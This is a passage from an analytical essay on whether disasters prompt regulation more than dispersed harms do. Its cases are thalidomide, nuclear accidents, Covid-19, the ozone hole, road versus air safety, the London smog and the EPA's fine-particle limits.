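Thalidomide is harder to fit into the theory because the harm came gradually and mostly outside the United States. By the late 1950s companies were selling this sedative in 46 countries, and doctors recommended it for morning sickness. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, by Tantibanchachai, reports that it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. In the United States an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The manufacturer had nevertheless given 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what counted as a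 trial. The official count of affected American babies was 17, although FDA records suggest that it missed dozens.

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was initially concerned with high prices and misleading advertisements, according to the FDA's historian John Swann. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, writes that few people in Congress listened. In July 1962, with his bill losing momentum, Kefauver told the press about thalidomide. The Washington Post reported how Kelsey had kept it off the market, and President John F. Kennedy signed the new law on October 10, according to the FDA. The birth defects had built up over years, but most Americans heard of them within a few weeks. News of dispersed harm can act as a focusing event if somebody has a reason to release it at the right moment.

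The new law also went well beyond the disaster. It required companies to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the old rules. Other parts of the law were closer to what had gone wrong, such as the requirement to submit plans for trials and keep records of who received the drugs. Laws passed in alarm may therefore go beyond the events that prompted them and include whatever their sponsors already wanted. This can have drawbacks. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and only 15.7 a year in the following decade, and critics said the law held back new medicines and raised prices.

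### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. The industry created its own institute, which inspected plants and compared their performance.

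Birkland concluded in *After Disaster* that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because nuclear politics was already so polarised. Reforms did follow Three Mile Island, but they came from the regulator, which already had the power to change its rules, and from the industry, which could set up an institute without anyone's permission. Neither had to wait for Congress to agree, so a study that counted only new statutes would miss most of the reforms.

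When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn other countries. The Soviet government admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden, where workers at a nuclear plant had detected high radiation two days after the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

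That response was fast but limited, because both conventions cover what governments do after an accident and neither makes a reactor less likely to explode.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 also received the highest rating on the international scale, yet IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that Chernobyl had sent fallout across much of Europe, while most of Fukushima's harm was in Japan. Governments also already had treaties on notification and assistance, so there was no equally obvious gap for a quick agreement to fill.

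### Covid-19 and the ozone hole

Commentators often called Covid-19 a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues checked it against Birkland's conditions for such events and found that it fully met only the condition about harm. The pandemic was rare but not sudden, and it wasn't confined to one area. Officials also knew about it before most of the public did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started its emergency procedures on January 7, 2020, but widespread news coverage didn't begin until February and March.

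Covid-19 took over the agenda in Congress. The researchers measured how often members mentioned new diseases in the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. They reported that mentions rose by almost 70 percent for each additional 1.7 million cases of Covid-19, but their model implies that mentions about doubled, because its coefficient of 0.706 is on a logarithmic scale.

Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including an $8.3 billion package for the health response and a $2 trillion package for the economy. These laws paid for testing, treatment and relief, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues expected Congress to reform public health once the crisis was over, but their evidence ends too early to show whether it did. Governments adopted an international pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years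 of negotiation. It is legally binding, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States has not joined.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu infected no more than 120 people a year, but fear of a pandemic led US policymakers to re-examine how they organised for health emergencies and who was liable for harm from vaccines. Because cases built up slowly, officials had time to prepare, whereas in 2020 they were busy responding to Covid-19. This is a partial exception to premise 2, since policymakers acted on a slow rise in cases. But they feared a sudden catastrophe, so it doesn't show that they would act on a harm that would stay slow.

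The ozone layer is a better example of how statistics can prompt action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. Then in 1985 scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica. There had been no explosion, and nobody could name a victim. The ozone had been thinning gradually for some time, but the discovery met Birkland's conditions because it was sudden, concerned a specific place, suggested future harm, and reached governments and the public at the same time.

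Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98 percent from 1990 levels. They were unusually well prepared. The United Nations Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing controls. Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science and won over an American administration that disliked regulation. If the measurement had been published in 1975, before any of this, it might have had much less effect.

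### Are people paying less attention to disasters?

Even a well-prepared proposal needs public attention, and there is some evidence that disasters now get less of it. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, measured public interest in 18 hurricanes by Google searches for each over one year. Six of the hurricanes came before the Covid-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic than before, and it stayed lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is that a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation has made focusing events less powerful.

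One advantage of measuring attention by searches is that they record what people looked up at the time, not what they tell a pollster later. Searches can also show whether one event drew attention away from another. *Public Attention to a Local Disaster Versus Competing Focusing Events* (Yeo and Knox, 2019) used them to compare the 2016 Louisiana flood with other disasters and news. Searches can also show whether people connect a storm to a larger problem. In the United States between 2006 and 2012, searches about climate change rose in the months after tropical cyclones.

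But Google Trends reports popularity relative to the highest point in the comparison, not the number of searches, so a storm can score lower because some other search was more popular. People also search for a hurricane for many reasons, such as deciding whether to evacuate, and a search doesn't show whether they want stricter building codes.

With only six hurricanes in each group, the choice of storms could also matter a lot. In the 2010s, a category 5 hurricane drew about 4.6 times as much online attention as a category 1 storm that did the same damage and killed as many people, so a few more of the strongest storms in the first group could make attention appear to fall. If attention did fall, the pandemic may not be the cause, because people's search habits and news sources changed over the same years. The finding is a reason to doubt that the next disaster will get as much attention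 as earlier ones did, but it is little evidence of whether legislators will act.

### The disasters that led to nothing

The cases above also share a more basic problem, which is that people remember disasters like the elixir deaths partly because they led to famous laws. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but that can be true even if most crises lead to no law.

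Premise 3 is a claim about what happens after disasters, so the relevant number is the share of disasters that lead to major laws. Suppose a country has 200 disasters in a century, and ten of them lead to major laws. That share is only 5 percent. A historian who starts with the ten laws will find a disaster behind every one and may conclude that disasters are very effective at producing laws.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, came closer to the second approach. They studied 85 countries that had reported their progress on reducing disaster risk under a UN agreement. Each government had scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers calculated the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared that change with the number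 of floods, storms and other natural hazards in the first period, and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected. They measured all of these against the country's own long-term average.

Most countries reported progress, but countries that had suffered more from disasters did not report more progress. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers accounted for income, starting scores and types of hazard. Individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan had both suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly moved.

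The study has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. Governments graded themselves, and one that had just handled a disaster badly might grade itself more harshly even while it was improving. A small death toll could also count as "severe". Australia's was almost three times its normal level, but that was only 21 people. The researchers added up events over several years, so they could have missed a single catastrophe that led to one important law. Industrial accidents may also have a stronger effect than storms, because there is a company to blame and a product to regulate.

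Still, if disasters had a large and general effect on policy, it should have shown up in some form across 85 countries. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, and change came after several. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a narrower form. A disaster can sharply speed up a law that people have already prepared, as in 1938 and 1962, but no bill is ready when most disasters happen.

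## Road deaths compared with air crashes

The drug laws and the nuclear accidents show how governments responded to particular disasters, but not how they would have treated the same harm spread across many small incidents. Driving and flying offer a closer comparison. Both are ways to travel and are regulated by the same governments, but road crashes mostly kill one or two people at a time, while air crashes sometimes kill dozens. Carmakers and airlines also differ in other ways, which might be enough to explain why governments treat road and air deaths differently.

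In the first half of 2026, an estimated 16,750 people died on American roads, according to NHTSA's *First Half 2026 Traffic Deaths Hit Near-Record Low*. The rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles was the second-lowest half-year rate in the country's history.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025 (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). A study in The Lancet Public Health estimated 1.34 million deaths for 2023, according to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper. Deaths are unlikely to have fallen by 13 percent in two years, since WHO data show a fall of only 9 percent between 2011 and 2025, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. Most of the difference probably comes from the two groups' different estimation methods.

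### From the first cars to the first standards

American road deaths rose for decades while driving became much safer per mile, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
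| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2011 | 32,479 | 1.10 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Americans did not tolerate these deaths at first. In the early 1920s about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16, according to the 99% Invisible radio documentary *The Modern Moloch*. Cities held parades and built monuments for the dead children. Judges, police and newspapers mostly blamed drivers, the historian Peter Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. One New York judge said in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all".

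The car lobby called itself "motordom". One of its members, Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity over casualties could soon bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on driving. He wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians should take more responsibility for their own safety. Norton writes that by 1930 motordom had "redefined the city street".

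Road deaths came one at a time in 1923, and people were furious about them, which is evidence against any theory that people ignore deaths just because they come one at a time. Public attitudes changed as blame moved from drivers to pedestrians. They may also have changed because more people had cars to defend, as the number of registered vehicles rose from 2.5 million in 1915 to 26.7 million in 1930. Norton's account suggests that the lobbying was important, but we can't tell from it how much opinion would have shifted without the lobbying.

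By the 1950s, safety campaigns mostly aimed at the driver, whom they called "the nut behind the wheel". The Federal Highway Administration notes that the federal government had no authority to make companies design safer cars. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the government left vehicle safety to the states, and more than half of them had no vehicle inspection law.

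Researchers were meanwhile learning how to make crashes easier to survive. Hugh De Haven was the only survivor of a midair collision in 1917, while training as a pilot, and became convinced that better design would have prevented his worst injuries. *Safety in accidents*, a history of his work, says that he founded a project to study injuries in plane crashes in 1942 and one for cars in 1953. He started with planes even though cars killed 27,007 Americans in 1942. His research led to new cockpits and seats for planes and safety features for cars, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*.

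Ford advertised a car on its safety in 1956, with the slogan "Exclusive New Lifeguard Design". Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time* that the model didn't sell and the industry dropped safety from its advertising.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 act

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, with a young lawyer named Ralph Nader as an unpaid adviser. That November Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. The book sold steadily but was not a sensation.

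General Motors (GM) hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* criticised carmakers for neglecting safety. The detectives asked his friends and relatives why he wasn't married. In February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard became suspicious. When Senator Abraham Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about this, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On March 22 GM's chief executive apologised at a hearing broadcast live on television, and the book became a bestseller.

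President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, 1966, after it passed the House 365 to 0 and the Senate 76 to 0. Johnson (1966), in *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, said that the country had until then "tolerated a raging epidemic of highway death". The Act required the government to set safety standards, starting with 1968 models, and banned the sale of new cars that didn't meet them. Companies also had to warn owners about defects and let inspectors into their factories.

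The law came 66 years after the earliest deaths in FHWA's table, and 1.49 million people died on the roads from 1900 to 1965. Measured from De Haven's car project in 1953, the delay was 13 years, and about 463,000 people died from 1954 to 1965. Both delays are long, so premise 2 is right that the response to road deaths was late. But "weakly" doesn't fit, because the law was strict. *Automotive News*, a trade paper, ran the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom".

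No crash prompted the act either, and the legislative process began before the scandal over GM's spying. Ribicoff's hearings were almost a year old by then, and Johnson had sent Congress a bill on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The scandal could still be called a focusing event, since it was sudden and shocking and had an identified victim, although he hadn't been in an accident. It probably made the law stricter and the votes more lopsided.

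The government also had to find out what caused road deaths. At the signing, Johnson complained that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused more accidents. The act provided for federal research and an annual report to Congress with accident statistics. The national database of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, goes back only to 1975, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics adjusts earlier figures to match the database's definition of a fatal crash.

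### Cutting road deaths without a disaster

According to the Levin Center, the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the new laws with saving more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. In a 2015 report cited by Weingroff, NHTSA credits government-mandated changes, mainly in car design, with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. That is about a sixth of the Center for Auto Safety's figure, over a slightly longer period.

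The larger figure seems to assume that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level. At 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles, the miles Americans drove from 1967 to 2014 would have led to about 5.6 million deaths, 3.5 million more than the actual total of about 2.1 million. But the rate was falling long before Congress regulated car design. It fell by an average of 3.1 percent a year from 1923 to 1966 and 2.6 percent a year from 1966 to 2024. The law can't explain the whole decline, so NHTSA's estimate is much easier to believe.

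Even so, the death rate seems to have stopped falling before the law passed. It rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then fell to 3.25 by 1976. Some of that fall had other causes, since deaths dropped by 16 percent in 1974 alone, when fuel was short and the country had lowered its speed limits.

Annual US road deaths fell by 42 percent between 1972 and 2011, although Americans were driving more than twice as many miles. It's hard to name a crash that caused the decline. Deaths later rose, reaching 43,230 in 2021, but they have fallen every year since. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that 2026 is on pace for a fifth straight decline.

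Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021, according to WHO. Over the same period, deaths fell by 36 percent in WHO's European region but rose by 17 percent in its African region. WHO recommends a "safe system" approach, which means designing roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive the mistakes they will inevitably make.

The best-known policy of this kind is Sweden's Vision Zero, which parliament adopted in 1997. Its goal is to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the roads, and it makes the road system's designers share responsibility with its users. Nader had made a similar argument to Ribicoff's committee in 1966, when he asked for a "second line of defense" for drivers who were drunk or looking out of the window.

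### How aviation learns from crashes

In 1926, Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of investigating aircraft accidents, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. That year 22,194 Americans died on the roads, and the federal government had no comparable duty to investigate their deaths. Commercial planes then carried only a handful of passengers, so big airline disasters can't explain why federal oversight of flying started so much earlier than federal oversight of driving.

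Air crashes explain some of the changes in US aviation oversight. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. The NTSB opened in 1967 with 185 staff from the old investigating body, and in 1975 it separated from the Department of Transportation. The separation matters because the NTSB often has to criticise decisions by the FAA, which is part of that department.

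The crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974, changed incident reporting in aviation. The crew, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died, according to FLYING, an aviation magazine. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA says no system existed for passing such details to other airlines. United had also reported the incident to the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*.

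United's flight was a **near miss**, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In April 1975 the FAA began a programme to collect reports of near misses, which the Aviation Safety Reporting System later replaced. Pilots are reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that can punish them, so NASA runs the system as a neutral third party. NASA removes details that could identify people, replacing airport names with "ZZZ", and people who report can gain immunity from FAA enforcement. By 2012 the system handled about 61,000 reports a year, according to General Aviation News (2012).

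Airline crashes are too rare to show reliably where the next one will happen. Near misses are far more common, so aviation can use statistics on them as road safety uses statistics on deaths. The FAA didn't do this before the Potomac collision. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aircraft and helicopters had 15,214 close-proximity events near Reagan National Airport, or about 13 a day. FlightGlobal reports that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. Of those events, 85 were serious, according to Gizmodo, and the FAA reviewed such near-collisions case by case.

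The FAA also had a more direct warning. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes how a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, and the FAA did neither. Thousands of small warnings over three years got about as much response as premise 2 would predict, even from an agency whose job is to prevent air crashes.

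After the collision, the FAA closed part of the route and in January 2026 published an interim rule. Congress was slower, and the main proposal there would require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB found that this equipment could have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before impact. In July 2026 the board's chairwoman wrote that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

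Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the transportation committees of both chambers agreed in November on the equipment rule but not on the terms for military aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced that the armed services committees had joined a final deal on December 7. Congress still had to vote on it.

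More than 22 months after the collision there was no new law, while the car safety act took less than 18 months from Ribicoff's first hearing to Johnson's signature. This comparison makes the response to road deaths look faster than it was, because it counts from the hearing and ignores the 65 years before it. Still, it suggests that a disaster doesn't always lead to a law sooner than a determined senator can.

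### Risk per mile and spending per life saved

The usual statistics for cars and planes use different denominators. For 1958, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) lists 5.32 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and 1.653 fatal airline accidents per million departures. Converting one rate to the other's terms requires knowing how far the planes flew and how many people died in each accident.

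Measuring risk per departure makes sense for planes because most of the danger is in taking off and landing. In the calculation Gigerenzer cited, a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles is about as risky as 12 miles of driving. The flight covers roughly 2,600 miles, so driving is about 200 times as dangerous per mile. If a 300-mile flight carried the same risk, driving would be only 25 times as dangerous per mile. Flying is much safer in both cases, but the ratio depends on the length of the flight.

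A lower death rate in the air also doesn't prove that governments value air passengers more. To show that, we'd need to know how much they are willing to spend to prevent one more death in the air and one more on the road. Suppose a warning device for airliners costs $300 million and prevents one collision that would kill 60 people, which is $5 million per life, and a new braking system for cars costs $1.5 billion and prevents 1,000 deaths, which is $1.5 million per life. A government that required the warning device but rejected the brakes would be treating road deaths as less important. But if the brakes prevented only 100 deaths, at $15 million each, the government could reject them without that bias, even though far more people die on the roads.

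NHTSA put the total cost of crashes to American society at $340 billion a year, or $1.37 trillion with lost quality of life included, according to Claims Journal. Costs this high suggest that many more safety features are worth buying, but a regulator still has to know what the next one costs and how many deaths it would prevent.

### Other explanations for the gap

Drivers feel in control of their risk, unlike airline passengers. That might justify lighter rules for motorists who endanger only themselves, but WHO says that more than half of the people who die on the world's roads aren't in a car. Many of them are motorcyclists, who chose their risk about as much as drivers did, but pedestrians had no control over the speed of the car that hit them. Control also doesn't explain why the public was far angrier with drivers in 1923 than in 1953, since drivers had as much control in both years.

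Another explanation is that there are far more drivers than airlines. The United States had 98.5 million licensed drivers in 1965, too many for inspectors to watch. That explains why speed limits are harder to enforce than flight rules, but not why car design went unregulated, since a handful of companies made most of the cars. The University of Delaware's history of the act names General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors among the industry giants that resisted. Congress could have set standards for them in 1956, when Ford was already advertising safer cars.

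Who pays for crashes and for safety seems to explain more. An airline that crashes a plane loses the plane, and frightened passengers may avoid other airlines as well. A carmaker usually loses nothing when one of its cars crashes, and it may sell the owner a replacement. The victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear most of the cost. The carmaker does have to pay for safer designs up front, and Ford's experience suggested that buyers wouldn't cover the cost. Carmakers therefore had more reason than airlines to fight safety rules.

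But this explanation depends partly on many people dying at once. Passengers stay away after an air crash because everybody hears about it. If planes killed the same number of people one at a time, in different cities and on different days, most customers would never notice, and airlines would lose much less business.

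## Air pollution and opioid deaths

A country can count its road deaths by adding up police reports of fatal crashes. No such report identifies a death from air pollution. A woman whose heart fails after forty years of breathing soot looks just like one whose heart would have failed anyway, and both death certificates list heart disease. An opioid overdose is easier to recognise because a coroner can test the blood. Even so, it took years for anyone to compile enough cases to see what was happening across the United States.

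### The London smog

On December 5, 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London, and the smog lasted five days. National Geographic writes that the government took it for another "pea-souper", the thick fog Londoners were used to, and was slow to respond. Florists ran out of flowers and undertakers out of coffins. The government counted 3,000 deaths for that week.

The usual estimate for the 1952 London smog later became 4,000 excess deaths, which the Greater London Authority's *1952 air quality in a modern context* (2022) also gives. That estimate covers only the sharp peak around the smog, but deaths stayed high after the air cleared. London's death rate was about 50 percent higher in January 1953 than a year before, and 40 percent higher in February. The Ministry of Health blamed influenza and attributed no deaths after December 20 to the smog.

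Fifty years later, epidemiologists checked whether influenza could explain the later deaths. From December 21 to the end of February, London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier. Using infection rates from a London doctor's practice and from the unvaccinated group in a vaccine trial that winter, the researchers estimated only 1,000 to 1,400 influenza deaths. To explain most of the excess, influenza would have had to infect people at four times the rate seen in the practice and kill twice the usual share of them.

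If pollution caused the rest of the deaths, the toll was about 12,000, the figure also given in Envirotec's *The lens of history* (2023). That estimate is less certain than the 4,000 because it uses a single earlier year as the baseline, and because January's dirty air, rather than the December smog, may have caused some of the later deaths. But dirty air in January was part of the same problem. Even with the week of the smog removed from the data, London's weekly deaths rose and fell with its pollution.

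Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in July 1956, 43 months after the smog. The US Congress had acted within eight months of the elixir deaths of 1937. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister at the time of the smog, had privately proposed a committee, arguing that the government couldn't do much but could look busy. The committee, led by the engineer Hugh Beaver, nevertheless recommended most of what became the act. The act limited dark smoke from chimneys, let councils create smokeless zones and helped households pay for new fireplaces.

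One reason for the delay is that much of the smoke came from people's own fires, so there was no single company to blame, as there had been with Massengill. Clean fuel was also expensive for the country. According to Envirotec, Britain was exporting its good coal to reduce its trade deficit and war debt, while people at home burned a low-quality kind called "nutty slack". The smog also didn't seem clearly new until someone counted the dead, and the count gave the public a total but didn't identify individual victims. The response was slow even though the smog killed thousands of people in a week, but the resulting law did reduce the smoke that people breathed on ordinary days.

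### The Six Cities study

Researchers found it much harder to establish whether ordinary dirty air was killing people, because there was no sudden peak in deaths to look for. They could compare death rates in clean and dirty cities, but people in the dirty ones might also have smoked more.

A Harvard team led by Douglas Dockery therefore followed individuals. Between 1974 and 1977, the researchers recruited adults at random in six cities in the eastern and midwestern United States, recorded whether they smoked and what other risks they faced, and measured the air. They then sent each participant a postcard every year asking whether the named person had died, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* (2024).

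*An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993) reported on 8,111 people followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the dirtiest city, Steubenville in Ohio, was 1.26 times the rate in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). The link was strongest for fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Pollution was associated with more deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, but not from other causes taken together. A hidden difference between the cities, such as poverty, is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would probably have raised other kinds of death too.

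If the ratio is right and pollution caused the whole difference in death rates, about a fifth of the deaths in Steubenville (0.26 divided by 1.26) would have come later if its air had been as clean as Portage's. The researchers knew the name of every participant who died, but they could not tell which deaths belonged to that fifth.

The study had thousands of people but only six cities, so some other difference between Steubenville and the rest might have skewed the results. A larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers, *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study*, covered about half a million adults in 151 metropolitan areas. It also linked fine particles to deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, with a mortality ratio of 1.17 between the dirtiest and cleanest areas.

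Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, dismissed both ratios as weak associations. He had a point, because an unmeasured difference between cities can produce a ratio of 1.2 much more easily than a ratio of 10. But a small ratio can still mean many deaths when everyone is exposed. Air that raises everyone's risk of death by 5 percent adds 5 percent to total deaths, more than the 2 percent added by a habit that triples the risk for 1 percent of the population.

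### From particle levels to a death count

An **exposure-response curve** gives the relative risk of death at each long-term particle level, compared with some clean level. To calculate a number of deaths from the curve, researchers need the share of deaths that would not have occurred in clean air. *Ischemic heart disease mortality due to fine particulate matter in Seoul* calculates that share as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk.

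Suppose a city has 8,000 deaths a year and its air averages 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Take 5 micrograms as clean, which is WHO's guideline, and suppose that every extra 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 8 percent. Then RR is 1.08, the share is about 7.4 percent, and the city has about 593 deaths a year from particles. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Rise in death rate per 10 micrograms | Clean level | Relative risk | Deaths per year |
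|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 5 | 1.04 | 308 |
| 8 percent | 5 | 1.08 | 593 |
| 8 percent | 2.5 | 1.10 | 734 |
| 13 percent (roughly the Six Cities result) | 5 | 1.13 | 920 |

The city's air and its death certificates are the same in every row.

A further problem for global estimates is that the early studies took place in fairly clean countries, so researchers had little direct evidence about cities with five or ten times as much pollution. *An Integrated Risk Function for Estimating the Global Burden of Disease*, published in 2014, filled this gap in its risk curve with studies of second-hand smoke, cooking fires and smoking, converting cigarettes into an equivalent dose of particles. A newer curve uses only studies of outdoor air, from 41 groups of people in 16 countries. *Contribution of fine particulate matter to present and future premature mortality* attributes the differences between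 the two curves mainly to the choice of studies, since the newer one includes more people who breathed very dirty air. For 2015, the newer curve gave 8.9 million deaths worldwide, compared with about 4 million from the older approach.

Recent estimates differ about as much as earlier ones. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths. This includes 4.9 million from outdoor particles, 2.8 million from household smoke and 470,000 from ozone, which add up to more than the total because the categories overlap. WHO's *A new roadmap towards improving air quality indexes* (2026) puts the total at 6.7 million.

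The highest recent figure comes from a model described in EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026), which estimated that 136 low- and middle-income countries could avoid 9.43 million deaths in one year by meeting WHO's guideline. That is almost twice the Health Effects Institute's worldwide figure of 4.9 million deaths from outdoor particles. Differences in method must account for most of the gap, since particle levels have hardly changed since 2020, according to WHO data reported in DevelopmentAid's *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health* (2026). Even the lower figure is about four times the number of people killed on the world's roads each year.

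### The fight over the data

In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limit on fine particles, an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, relying heavily on the Harvard and Cancer Society studies. The limit threatened to cost power companies and other industries a lot of money. That January, when Dockery went to testify to Congress, he met people in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* reports that they worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, a group with industry backing. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to publish the raw records.

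The researchers agreed instead to let outsiders check their work. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by the EPA and the motor industry, appointed a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski. The team first audited a sample of the original records and recalculated the published results. Then it tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out, such as climate and other pollutants.

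The team's report in 2000 largely confirmed both studies. It also found that particles seemed to do less harm to people with more education, and that sulphur dioxide was linked to mortality as well, so fine particles may not have been the only cause. No reanalysis could rule out every unmeasured difference between cities, but this one made it hard to claim that Harvard was hiding a mistake. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes later attacks from Congress and from within the EPA on the study's "secret science".

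These dates partly conflict with premise 2, that governments regulate dispersed harm late and weakly. The limit came very late if we count from the start of the harm, since people had been breathing soot for generations. But it came less than four years after the Six Cities paper, without any disaster. The EPA could act that quickly because the Clean Air Act already required it to review its limits every five years, so Congress didn't have to pass a new law. The agency has since tightened the limit twice, to 12 micrograms in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

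### How the EPA values these deaths in 2026

So far, the 2024 limit has survived its main legal challenge. Industry groups and several states sued, and the EPA, under a new administration, also asked the court to strike the limit down. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously refused on June 26, 2026, as Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which published Arnett's paper, has since joined other campaign groups in asking the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Watts Up With That?'s *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (2026).

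For decades the EPA estimated how many deaths a clean air rule would prevent and gave them a dollar value, so it could compare the benefits with the cost to industry. For the 2024 limit, it found $46 billion in health benefits by 2032, far more than the cost, according to Undark (2026). In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The change first appeared in a rule on power plant emissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

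The EPA said its earlier dollar values were too uncertain and that it would resume assigning them when it was "confident enough in the modeling". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that leaving out a dollar value did not mean ignoring people's health. But the rule that introduced the change contains no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution’s health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*.

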